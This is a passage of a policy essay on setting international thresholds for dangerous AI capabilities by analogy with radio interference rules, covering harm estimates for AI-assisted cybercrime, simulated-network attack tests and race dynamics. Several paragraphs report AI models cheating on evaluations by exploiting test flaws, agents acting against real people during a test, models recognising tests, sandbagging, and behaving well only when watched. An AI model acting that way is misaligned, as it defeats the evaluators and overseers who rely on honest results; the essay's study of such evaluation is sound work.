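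A company may even use more than one definition of harm. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with California law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In it, OpenAI notes that its older framework may define catastrophic risk differently.

Developers also attach different consequences to crossing a threshold. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model at the High level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the Critical level, safeguards must also be in place during development. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and does not promise to follow the recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

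States couldn't simply adopt one company's wording as a common threshold, because the wording changes too often. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. In April 2026, Google DeepMind (2025) added a new kind of threshold, "tracked capability levels", to its framework for some domains. Even a year-long study would need to fix its own definitions at the start.

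In March 2024, Western and Chinese scientists instead jointly proposed "red lines", a term Schuett and colleagues use for abilities that would be unacceptable whatever the safeguards. One is that no AI system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. A red line in this sense needs no release condition, since restricting access wouldn't make the model acceptable. This avoids having to measure safeguards, but it rules out the trusted-access schemes that companies use to give defenders their most capable models.

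EU rules already call for some of the calculation that a protection criterion would need. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the code of practice expects developers of the most advanced models to model and estimate systemic risks. The code calls for "state of the art" methods but doesn't say what they are, and experts have not agreed on any. Two developers could therefore both try to follow the code and get results that nobody can compare.

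### Calculating expected harm

Anterola and colleagues build on a 2024 paper in which Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung recommended basing misuse thresholds on expected harm. Estimates of harm would help set capability thresholds, but would not alone determine whether a company may release a model.

For each type of attack, the expected harm per year is:

E[H] = N × P × h

Here N stands for attempts, P for the chance of success and h for the average harm per success. The harm that AI adds is the difference between this figure with AI and without it, summed over all types of attack:

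ΔE[H] = Σ (E[H] with AI − E[H] without AI)

The result applies to a model that anyone can use through the developer's servers, for which the exposure factor, s, is 1. For any other release condition, the method multiplies the result by that condition's value of s.

For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, and divide this among ten types of attack. For phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving away passwords, they assume that there are 80 million attempts a year, that one in ten succeeds, and that each success costs $10,000. This gives a yearly loss of $80 billion.

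They then suppose that a model as capable as Mythos Preview leads to 20% more attempts, of which 12% succeed:

16 million × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion

For attacks that take over a large company's network and demand a ransom, the same calculation multiplies 5,000 extra attempts by a 60% success rate and $4 million per success, which gives $12 billion. All ten types together come to $67.9 billion a year.

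Almost none of the inputs are measurements. The $500 billion figure comes from earlier research that combined UK and US victim surveys with spending on security, and its 90% confidence interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues chose the amounts for each type of attack so that they would add up to this total. They also estimated most of the increases in attempts and success rates themselves. The 60% figure comes from a test on a simulated network, but multiplying their estimates for each step of such an attack gives 8.4%. They leave this sevenfold gap as an open question.

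The calculation counts only the extra attempts and assumes that AI doesn't help the criminals who were already phishing. If their success rate also rose from 10% to 12%, the added harm from phishing would be $35.2 billion instead of $19.2 billion.

Another assumption, that defenders gain no benefit from AI, works in the opposite direction. About 73% of the added harm in the model comes from common attacks such as phishing, against which Anterola and colleagues think AI defences are most mature. If defences cancelled half of that harm, the total would fall to $43.1 billion, or to $18.25 billion if they cancelled all of it.

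### From tolerable harm to each developer's share

The exposure factor plays a role similar to the losses between a transmitter and a satellite. Anterola and colleagues break it down as:

s = A × C × T × D + L

A is the share of attackers who get access to the model, C is how much of its ability the safeguards leave them, T is how heavily they can use it, and D is the share of misuse that goes undetected. L allows for leaks, such as theft of the model. When access is limited to vetted customers, A ranges from 1% for unskilled criminals to almost 100% for state-backed attackers, who can pose as legitimate users.

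The table gives the resulting harm from one model at the level of Mythos Preview. The three columns use the low, central and high estimates of the cost of cybercrime.

| Release condition | Low ($ billion a year) | Central ($ billion a year) | High ($ billion a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | 27.2 | 135.8 | 271.6 |
| Public access | 13.6 | 67.9 | 135.8 |
| Public access with safety filters | 7.9 | 39.3 | 78.7 |
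| Vetted customers | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Internal use | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |

Under the central estimates, releasing downloadable weights leads to more than 400 times as much harm as giving access only to vetted customers. That gap is larger than the factor of about 300 between the strictest and loosest limits that the studies near 24 GHz left open. But the exposure factors for each type of AI access are also the authors' own estimates, not based on measurements, so the input that matters most is among the least certain.

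Suppose states decided to tolerate $1 billion a year. The highest acceptable exposure would be:

$1 billion / $67.9 billion = 1.5%

The developer would have to reduce exposure to 1.5% of its level under public access, a cut of about 18 dB. This limit would be about 7% using the low estimate of the cost of cybercrime and about 0.7% using the high estimate.

This calculation covers one model, but a protection criterion covers all sources together. If four developers each had a model this capable and divided the $1 billion equally, each would be allowed $250 million of expected harm, which would limit each model's exposure to about 0.4% of public access. Releasing one model to vetted customers causes $320 million of expected harm, well within the $1 billion limit, but releasing all four that way would exceed it, at $1.28 billion.

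Adding the four together is reasonable only when exposure is low. Suppose each company mistakenly lets in 1.5% of attackers. If the mistakes are independent, an attacker who applies to all four has about a 6% chance of getting access to at least one model, so dividing the allowance by four is about right. If the same false identity fools all four companies, the total stays close to 1.5%, and dividing by four is too strict. If one company offers its model to everyone, attackers can use that model, so the other three companies' caution achieves little.

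Other splits could also be fair, since an equal one would give a company with a hundred million users the same allowance as one with a million. A fifth developer would reduce every share to about 0.3%, unless the first four had kept part of the allowance in reserve, as ITU-R does for minor sources of interference. Models with downloadable weights would be hard to fit in at all. A single one would use 136 times the whole allowance, and its developer couldn't recall the copies.

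Anterola and colleagues took the $1 billion figure from California's SB 53, which uses more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident as part of its definition of a catastrophic risk. They apply it to a year's total from millions of mostly small crimes, and acknowledge the mismatch. No government has chosen $1 billion a year as a tolerable loss.

Applying radio practice would give a much looser figure. If existing cybercrime were the noise and the harm added by AI were the interference, the common criterion of −10 dB would allow AI to add 10%, or $50 billion a year. The $1 billion figure is 0.2%, or −27 dB. Neither figure follows from the evidence. Engineers may accept a 10% rise in noise because they can build links with a safety margin, but victims of fraud may reasonably object to a 10% rise in fraud.

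The proposed cyber threshold doesn't depend on any of these sums. Anterola and colleagues would require stronger safeguards once a model sometimes completes an entire simulated attack on a company network within a fixed computing budget. They argue that a change from never succeeding to sometimes succeeding is harder to dispute than a particular success rate, and that it would justify a threshold even if the dollar figures changed.

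That makes the threshold more robust, but unlike a radio emission limit, it no longer follows from a tolerable level of harm. By their own estimates, a publicly available model that never completes the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion of harm a year by helping with phishing and other simple crimes. A developer could therefore stay below the capability threshold while its model caused about fifty times the $1 billion of harm allowed.

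### Why biology has no number

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues describe six stages, from planning to evading detection, and multiply the chances of success at each. The hardest stages therefore limit the overall chance most. If planning succeeds half the time and all the other stages together succeed once in a thousand attempts, an AI system that made planning always succeed would only raise the overall chance from 0.05% to 0.1%.

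Some stages offer several routes to the same result, though, and an attacker needs only one of them to work. If two independent routes each have a 10% chance of working, the attacker has a 19% chance of getting through the stage. Treating every stage as a single obstacle therefore underestimates the chance that an attack succeeds.

The structure is clear enough, but there is little data to put into it. Police reports and security companies provide some evidence about how often cyberattacks happen and succeed. Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare that experts have to estimate the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm per success. They can make their estimates more consistent, but they have too few attacks to check them against.

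The available trials don't fill the gap. In Anthropic's own tests, people who used its Claude Opus 4.5 model scored 1.97 times as high on written laboratory plans as those without it, just short of the factor of 2 that the company had set in advance as a warning sign. A later model, Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful. The trials were small and reported without confidence intervals, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 may be due to chance, as may the difference between the two models. People who write a better plan also may not be able to carry it out.

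Anterola and colleagues therefore propose only the form a threshold might take. Experts would estimate how much AI improves the chance of success at each stage, and a simulation would combine their estimates. The threshold would apply if the overall improvement exceeded a preset factor, such as 2, at the 90th percentile of the simulated results. The improvement would have to come mainly from stages that depend on materials and practical skill, since current models have already made the early, informational stages much easier.

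States could accept measuring biological harm in casualties and cyber harm in dollars. Each radio service has its own protection criterion, and the experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues agreed that different types of harm should have different risk thresholds (1.22 on a scale from −2 to 2). But each criterion would need its own evidence, and most of the evidence for biology doesn't exist yet.

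### Measuring the pace of AI research

The concern about automated AI research is that faster progress could make every other risk harder to manage. Such research causes no particular kind of harm by itself, so Anterola and colleagues measure the pace of progress and leave harm out of the calculation.

They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests of AI ability. The rate of progress between two of a company's models is:

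r = (C₂ − C₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

C is a model's score and t is its release date. A company crosses the threshold if this rate is at least five times its past trend over at least three months.

The figure of five comes from OpenAI's wording, and Anterola and colleagues reconcile it with Anthropic's. A company that moves at five times the normal pace for three months makes 15 months of progress, so it gains 12 months. A company that moves at twice the normal pace for a year also gains 12 months. The two thresholds match only if "several months" in OpenAI's framework means three and both companies measure progress against the same trend.

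Anthropic scored Mythos Preview, for example, at 161 on its own version of the index, compared with 145 for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out 134 days earlier. That is a rate of 43.6 points a year. Anthropic's earlier models had improved by about 16.4 points a year, so progress was 2.7 times as fast, well short of five times. At the old pace, the score would have risen by 6 points in those 134 days instead of 16. The extra 10 points equal about seven months of progress at the old pace.

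A test like this is relatively easy to check, but it can be met only after progress has accelerated. A company could also delay a release to keep its measured rate down. Anthropic's threshold also covers expected acceleration. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced in a securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold. The company based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, its report on Claude Mythos 5.2 had concluded, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold.

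An outside body could recalculate a rate from published scores but would have trouble checking a company's private expectations. However, a threshold that can be triggered only after the scores are published may leave little time to act.

Anthropic's latest wording narrows the difference. Under version 3.4 of its policy, the threshold is met only if AI progress is twice as fast as the company would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice the fastest sustained pace it saw before AI contributed much. If automation only offset a slowdown elsewhere, the company would not consider the threshold met. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

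### Can anyone quantify the harm?

Engineers in other industries have estimated the risk of rare disasters for decades. Jackson and colleagues point to a 1975 study of US nuclear reactors, which broke a major accident down into smaller failures, estimated the chance of each and combined the estimates. This works when engineers can list most of the ways a system might fail. Like the participants in the OECD workshop, Jackson and colleagues doubt that anyone can do this for general-purpose AI. They add that the AI's errors can be hard to notice.

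Schuett and colleagues found experts hesitant about quantitative or semi-quantitative thresholds. Support averaged only 0.62, and 32% of those who answered neither agreed nor disagreed, the highest share for any statement in the survey. Respondents wanted risk thresholds to inform deployment decisions (1.22), but were evenly balanced on a strict rule forbidding companies to deploy systems above the threshold (0.00). Their main reason was that risk estimates are unreliable.

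They also agreed little on how to set a tolerable level. Expert opinion (0.63), thresholds from other industries (0.61) and weighing costs against benefits (0.59) all received similar, lukewarm support. The survey took place in autumn 2024, before Anterola and colleagues published their estimates, but those estimates would probably not have reassured anyone who doubted the inputs.

Such doubts are the main argument for capability thresholds without a harm figure. A developer can test whether a model completes a simulated attack without first estimating how many criminals will use it. Anthropic's policy goes further and no longer specifies most tests in advance, because the company expects both the tests and the necessary safeguards to change. Instead, Anthropic wants developers to make a strong argument that their models won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely. It admits that developers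 may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument, and suggests that outside bodies should eventually judge the arguments.

But capability thresholds have measurement problems too. The surveyed experts were almost as worried about the limits of model evaluations (1.21) as about the lack of reliable ways to estimate risk (1.23). Choosing which capability triggers safeguards also still requires judging how much harm is acceptable, even if nobody writes that judgement down. And without a figure for harm, states can't work out how strong the safeguards should be or how to divide an allowance among developers.

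A rough figure may be enough for some decisions. Jackson and colleagues describe a method that places risks in bands instead of giving exact probabilities, which would suit the cyber estimates. Depending on the estimate used for the cost of cybercrime, one model with public access adds between $13.6 billion and $135.8 billion a year, so it exceeds a $1 billion allowance even at the lowest estimate. Four models for vetted customers would add between about $0.25 billion and $2.5 billion, which could be below or above the allowance, so the same estimates can't establish whether that arrangement is acceptable. Better figures on the cost of cybercrime would help, but states would also need to know how many attackers get past the vetting. Developers have the data to measure this.

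## Could states agree on how to measure a dangerous capability?

States would need to agree on the inputs to tests of dangerous AI capabilities, just as the 24 GHz studies needed a baseline antenna pattern and a model of how signals weaken with distance. A model that breaks into a simulated network in 2 of 10 attempts might never succeed with a smaller computing budget, and might succeed more often with better tools. Two governments using different budgets or tools could therefore test the same model honestly and still disagree about whether it had crossed a capability threshold.

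### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The cyber threshold that Anterola and colleagues propose relies on a test called The Last Ones, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built. It simulates a company network of about 20 machines, and a complete attack takes 32 steps. AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. The AI model being tested starts with access to the network and works without human help. AISI usually gives it 10 runs, each with a limit of 100 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and counts how many steps it completes in each run.

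The network is easier to attack than a well-defended real one. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that it has no active defenders and that models face no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI also built an attack route into it.

The table combines figures from Anterola and colleagues with a later result for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) published that result after testing the model jointly with AISI.

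| Model | Release | Average steps out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 (with a tenth of the budget) | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | about 11 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 |

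No model released before 2026 completed the attack. By July 2026, four closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) had completed it, and the best did so in 7 of 10 runs.

The Mythos Preview row probably mixes two versions of the model. AISI's first result was 3 of 10, and the 6 of 10 came from a later version, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* If six runs completed all 32 steps, an overall average of 22 would mean the other four averaged only 7, so the average seems more likely to belong to the earlier version. An agreed study would have to specify the exact version, because developers can improve a model without changing its name.

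### What a shared protocol would have to fix

Models did up to 59% better with a budget of 100 million tokens than with 10 million, according to AISI results that Anterola and colleagues cite. Performance had not levelled off, and it rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each tenfold increase added about the same amount. At the highest rate, a model that averaged 10 steps with 10 million tokens would average about 16 with 100 million and perhaps 22 with a billion. A model could therefore stay below a threshold in the test but exceed it when an attacker uses more tokens.

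States would also have to decide whether to set the budget in tokens or in money. AISI estimates that a run of 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, but $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro. For $85, an attacker could buy about 7 billion tokens from DeepSeek. DeepSeek's model got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same number of tokens, but the result might be different on the same amount of money.

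The budget is one part of elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's full ability. Another part is the scaffold, the software that lets a model run commands and keep track of its work. AISI says its simple scaffold lowers success rates on its shorter cyber tasks. It also thinks it slightly underestimated models with downloadable weights because it didn't tune its set-up for them.

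A government that wanted its own companies' models to look safe would have reason to prefer weak elicitation, while its rivals would prefer strong elicitation. These governments could agree on a baseline and allow sensitivity analyses, as at 24 GHz. Every laboratory would start with the same scaffold and could then show how much its own tools add.

The choice of tasks can change which model looks more dangerous. On AISI's expert-level short tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. But Mythos Preview did better on the simulated network.

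Testers also need a rule on whether to switch off a model's safeguards. AISI and CAISI tested US models with safeguards off, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. OpenAI reports that in its tests of attempts to get round cyber safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures help to estimate how much of a model's ability an attacker can use, but they don't measure the ability itself. The calculation of expected harm already has a separate factor for safeguards, so testing capability with safeguards on would count them twice. Usually only the developer of a closed model can switch its safeguards off, so a foreign government would need the developer's cooperation.

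A model's score can depend on how testers treat runs that are cut short by technical faults. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that in a harder AISI test, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs before an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. Its score is 100% if the testers exclude that run and 92% if they count it as a failure. The difference hardly matters for such a capable model, but it could matter for one near a threshold.

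Cheating by models is harder to handle. In July 2026 AISI reported finding it in all its cyber capability evaluations. A model that reaches its goal by exploiting a flaw in the test software hasn't carried out the intended attack, but the ability to find flaws is also what makes an attacker dangerous. Testers would have to decide before the first run whether such successes count, and someone would have to read the transcripts to find them.

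The test method would also need a rule on isolation from the internet. AISI has disclosed that AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber test. If one laboratory cuts its test off from the internet and another doesn't, their scores may differ for that reason alone.

### How many runs are enough?

Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a model's true success rate. With 2 successes in 10, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.03 to 0.56, and with 6 it is roughly 0.26 to 0.88. These intervals overlap so much that the difference between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview could be luck. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which introduces an openly available set of simulated networks, also reports that results vary a lot from run to run, so the problem isn't limited to AISI's test.

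Ten failures don't prove that a model can't complete the attack, either. A model that succeeds a quarter of the time would still fail all ten attempts about 6% of the time. Counting the steps it completes helps, because a model that usually stops at step 11 is probably a long way from completing all 32.

Anterola and colleagues want testers to pre-register (publish in advance) the number of runs. Under their rule, a model crosses the threshold if the lower end of the confidence interval is above zero. With the type of interval they use, this happens after any success, so a single lucky run can still decide the result, which the rule was meant to prevent. For 1 success in 10 runs, the lower end is 0.0025, so Kimi K3 would cross the threshold because of one run.

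The rule also makes the result depend on how many runs the testers do. A model with a 5% chance of success per run has a 40% chance of crossing the threshold in 10 runs and a 92% chance in 50.

A stricter rule could require the lower end to exceed a minimum success rate, such as 5%. But GPT-5.5 would then have stayed below the threshold on its first result, 2 of 10, and crossed it on the 3 of 10 that AISI reported in May. More runs would reduce this element of luck. About 250 would be enough to estimate a 20% success rate to within 5 percentage points. At $85 each, they would cost about $21,000, which is trivial for a government, though checking the transcripts would cost extra.

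AISI has also released a tool that keeps adding runs until the estimate is stable. That saves money, but states would have to agree on the stopping rule beforehand, because otherwise a laboratory could stop as soon as it got a result it liked.

### What governments have measured together

Government institutes already have a forum for this work. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US as members, but not China.

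One of the network's joint exercises tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, and six other members took part (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025).

The network's third exercise, published in July 2025, moved on to agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

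AISI reports that agents in the tests across languages passed about 40% of the time in English. The best result in any language was about 57% for one model and about 35% for the other, which AISI identifies only as A and B. The highest pass rates in the earlier exercise, which used conversations, were about 99%. Models did slightly better in English overall, but for some combinations of model and topic there was no clear difference, and for others they did worse in English. The data sets were small, and the two exercises used different models and topics, so the drop from 99% gives only a rough idea of how much less safe agents are than models in conversation.

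These figures compare languages and models. They don't measure how much two countries' institutes would disagree if both ran the same test on the same model, which is what states would most need to know before relying on each other's results.

The third exercise appears to be the network's latest joint round, but some pairs of members have since tested models together. South Korea and Singapore checked whether agents leak sensitive data during everyday tasks (Singapore AISI, *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks*, 2026). The UK and the US tested Kimi K3 in July 2026 but published only joint results, so outsiders can't tell how closely the two institutes' results would have matched if each had tested alone.

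Meanwhile, the network published a list of agreed practices and open questions in February 2026, introduced in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. It completed its first best-practice document in July. According to a summary by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*, evaluators should record the model, settings, prompts and scoring methods, and adjust the prompts and settings to measure a model's abilities fairly.

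That covers much of what a shared protocol needs, but only for multiple-choice and open-ended questions. The guidance leaves out tests of agents, such as The Last Ones. It also leaves out studies of how much a model helps people, which a threshold for biological weapons would need. According to NAAIMES (2026), the network's own document, new evaluators will probably start with automated tests. That is a sensible place to begin, but states would still have to agree on the tests that matter most for dangerous capabilities.

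### When models outgrow the test

AISI built harder networks after models began completing The Last Ones. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that those two models had solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never had.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), although a set-up error had given the model a head start. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer".

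AISI's shorter tasks are also becoming too easy to measure what the models can do. Mythos Preview completed the six longest of them every time, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. Without that limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate the length of task the models can handle. METR, a non-profit that makes similar estimates for software tasks, warned in November 2026 that abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

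This matters less for setting a threshold than for ranking models. If states had agreed that the first complete attack on The Last Ones would trigger extra safeguards, the trigger would have worked in April 2026, whatever later models scored. The next, higher threshold would be more difficult, because states would need a harder test ready before any model could pass it.

Models can still score higher on other tests. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on the company's own tasks, and *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (Irregular, 2026) concludes that the model could find and exploit serious flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% for evasion, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%, but the two models' scores on Zero Energy were as far apart as possible. These results don't contradict each other, because the tests measure different abilities, but a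 government could cite whichever result suited it.

Evaluators can also update an old test. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test based on known software flaws, but only 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The new flaws may be harder to exploit, or the model may have learned about the old ones in training. Either way, the two scores aren't directly comparable.

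CAISI's approach offers a way round this by putting results from many tests on one scale. Its method resembles those used to mark exams, which estimate how hard the questions are as well as how able the candidates are. A model 400 points above another has ten times the odds of solving a given task, so if the lower model has a 50% chance, the higher one has a 91% chance. States could set a threshold in points and keep it the same when they replaced tasks that were no longer useful, provided that enough models had been tested on both the old and new tasks.

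### Models that recognise a test

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety report it published in November 2026, describes signs that the model detected when it was being tested. Test environments can reveal a lot about who is running the test. In April AISI reported that an agent in its isolated test system had identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one operator, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

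A model that recognises a test could deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. A model that completes the attack has the ability, but one that fails may either lack it or be sandbagging. AISI has evaluated ten methods for detecting sandbagging, and a protocol could require testers to use the best of them whenever a model scored below a threshold.

A model's ability to recognize that it is being tested is a bigger problem when the test measures how the model tends to behave, such as whether it evades human oversight. A model that behaved well only during tests could pass every such test.

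Secret tasks would at least make it harder to prepare a model for a particular test. The usual worry with AI tests is that a developer will train its model on the questions to raise the score, but in a test for dangerous abilities, a developer or government that wants to hide what its model can do might train it to fail.

The difficulty is that developers also want to keep their models secret. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a trial at Google DeepMind that used a secure computing environment to protect both sides. Singapore's institute and another evaluator, AVERI, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unreleased prompts, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. The trial is encouraging, but Flash-Lite is a small, older model, and sending it prompts is much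 simpler than running a long attack on a simulated network.

Secrecy also weakens the ITU's method, which relies on rivals to check each other's work. A government can't look for mistakes in tasks that another government keeps secret. Several countries could each write some of the tasks and publish them once they were no longer in use.

Even with a good protocol, some results will be too uncertain to place a model clearly above or below a threshold. Such results should be reported as a range, but somebody still has to decide whether the extra safeguards apply. States could require them unless the whole range lies below the threshold, or only if the whole range lies above it. Kimi K3 succeeded once in 10 runs, which gives a range of 0.25% to 45% for its success rate. If the threshold were 5%, the first rule would have required extra safeguards and the second would not. CAISI published the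 result on 23 July 2026, and Moonshot had announced that anyone would be able to download the weights by 27 July.

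## Where does the analogy fail?

Seven differences between radio and AI could undermine the comparison, and the table ranks them from most to least damaging. One is speed, since the ITU's four-year cycle would be far too slow for a model like Kimi K3.

| Difference | Does radio have it too? | Consequence for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint may cost a state its lead | Partly | Rules the practice out if governments think the risk is low |
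| No law links test scores to harm | Partly | Rules out calculated limits for the rarest disasters |
| The technology changes within months | Much less | Rules out a four-year cycle, but not faster studies |
| Developers can build and use models in secret | Partly | Calls for redesign |
| A few companies hold the key data | Yes, but less severely | Calls for redesign |
| Most people at risk have no experts at the table | Yes, but less severely | Calls for redesign |
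| A threshold restrains an activity instead of sharing out a resource | Partly | Calls for a broader bargain |

### Does restraint pay?

Radio users often have a selfish reason to cooperate. If two neighbouring countries put television stations on the same frequency, viewers in both lose the picture. But a government that holds back an AI model loses the benefits immediately and may also lose its lead over a rival.

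States don't always share an interest in preventing radio interference. Leakage from 5G base stations near 24 GHz harms weather forecasts but not the 5G networks themselves. During the Cold War, some governments deliberately jammed foreign broadcasts. So the ITU has experience with one-sided harm, but it can rely less on self-interest in those cases.

Recent work in game theory tests whether self-interest rules out restraint in AI. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives a pessimistic answer. It measures a state's security as:

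own capability − ψ × rival's capability

where ψ is a positive number that represents the strength of the rivalry. A state that pauses while its rival continues always becomes less secure, so both race. But this follows directly from the formula, which has no term for a disaster that would hurt both states.

Models that include such a disaster give more varied results. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, models two countries choosing between a normal and an accelerated pace. They tend to accelerate if the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived risk. If the perceived risk is greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, finds that adding cumulative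 risks such as misuse could create conditions for cooperation.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad the disaster would have to be. Two states each decide whether to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance at nearly all economically relevant work, or to pause. If a state that raced wins, there is a 15% chance that humans lose control of its AI, which is a catastrophe for both states. A state does best to pause alongside a rival that pauses if:

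C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e⁻ᴮ) × q − 1

Here C is the harm from losing control, relative to the value of winning safely. W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. B reflects how much racing improves a state's chances, and q is the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice.

For two equally matched states in a winner-takes-all contest (W = 1, q = 0.5), with B = 1.5, one of the values the paper uses, the formula gives 1.6. Each state will keep to a mutual pause if it thinks losing control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. For a state to pause even while its rival races, that ratio would have to be about 8.9.

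Between those two figures, both a mutual pause and a mutual race are stable. Each state prefers the pause but fears being the only one to stop. Katzke and Futerman (2024) call this a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each state does better by racing no matter what the other does.

Roussel and colleagues write that states are most tempted to cut corners when they are evenly matched. Yet by their own formula, a mutual pause is easiest to sustain between equals. If one state has a 73% chance of winning, the weaker one will keep to the pause only if the cost is at least 2.8. A Lawfare essay also argues that a closer race makes a truce more sensible, because both powers would then get transformative AI at about the same time and neither would dominate.

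In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model a race between two AI companies, but they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, while a company that races advances at speed 1. If the leading company's AI gets ahead of safety research, a disaster could end both companies' profits.

| Effective risk of disaster from racing | Stable strategies |
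|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, with no permanent joint restraint |
| Between the two cutoffs | Both racing and restraint |
| Above (1 − g)α | Restraint, but not unconditional racing |

α measures how much a company's own progress raises its profits, and β how much its rival's progress lowers them. In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a risk of 0.9, both companies would be better off restraining themselves together. But a leader that slows down against a rival determined to race earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced too. That small loss is enough to keep the race going. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain.

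In these models, whether states restrain themselves depends heavily on how dangerous governments believe AI to be. The models don't show whether states will do so, because nobody has measured the inputs. Abraham and colleagues conclude that incentives will favour acceleration until coordination rests on "common knowledge of the global risks". A joint technical study could help create that knowledge, because each government would see the evidence and know that the others had seen it too.

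A study could find less risk than governments feared, which would strengthen the case for racing. If governments already think the risk is low, they have little reason to commission a study that might lead to restrictions on them. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warns that rapid progress on governance may become politically feasible only after a crisis.

A study does at least commit governments to less than a limit does. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends that government experts meet regularly to discuss how to assess and reduce AI risks, which would not require either side to make concessions. It leaves red lines until the two sides have built some trust. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes that states agree in advance on warning signs, such as rapid growth in the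 share of AI research that AI does by itself. Neither proposal requires the two governments to agree on privacy, censorship or military use.

### No law of harm

Engineers can calculate how a radio signal weakens with distance, check the answer with a real transmitter, and switch it off if the signal disrupts a receiver. Nobody can safely test a prediction that an AI model would cause a pandemic in this way, because the test would involve releasing the model and risking the pandemic.

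The link between AI ability and harm is also much weaker than a law of physics. Scholefield and colleagues note that even the "scaling laws" connecting training compute to performance are only observed patterns. No comparable pattern connects a test score to the number of people a model will hurt.

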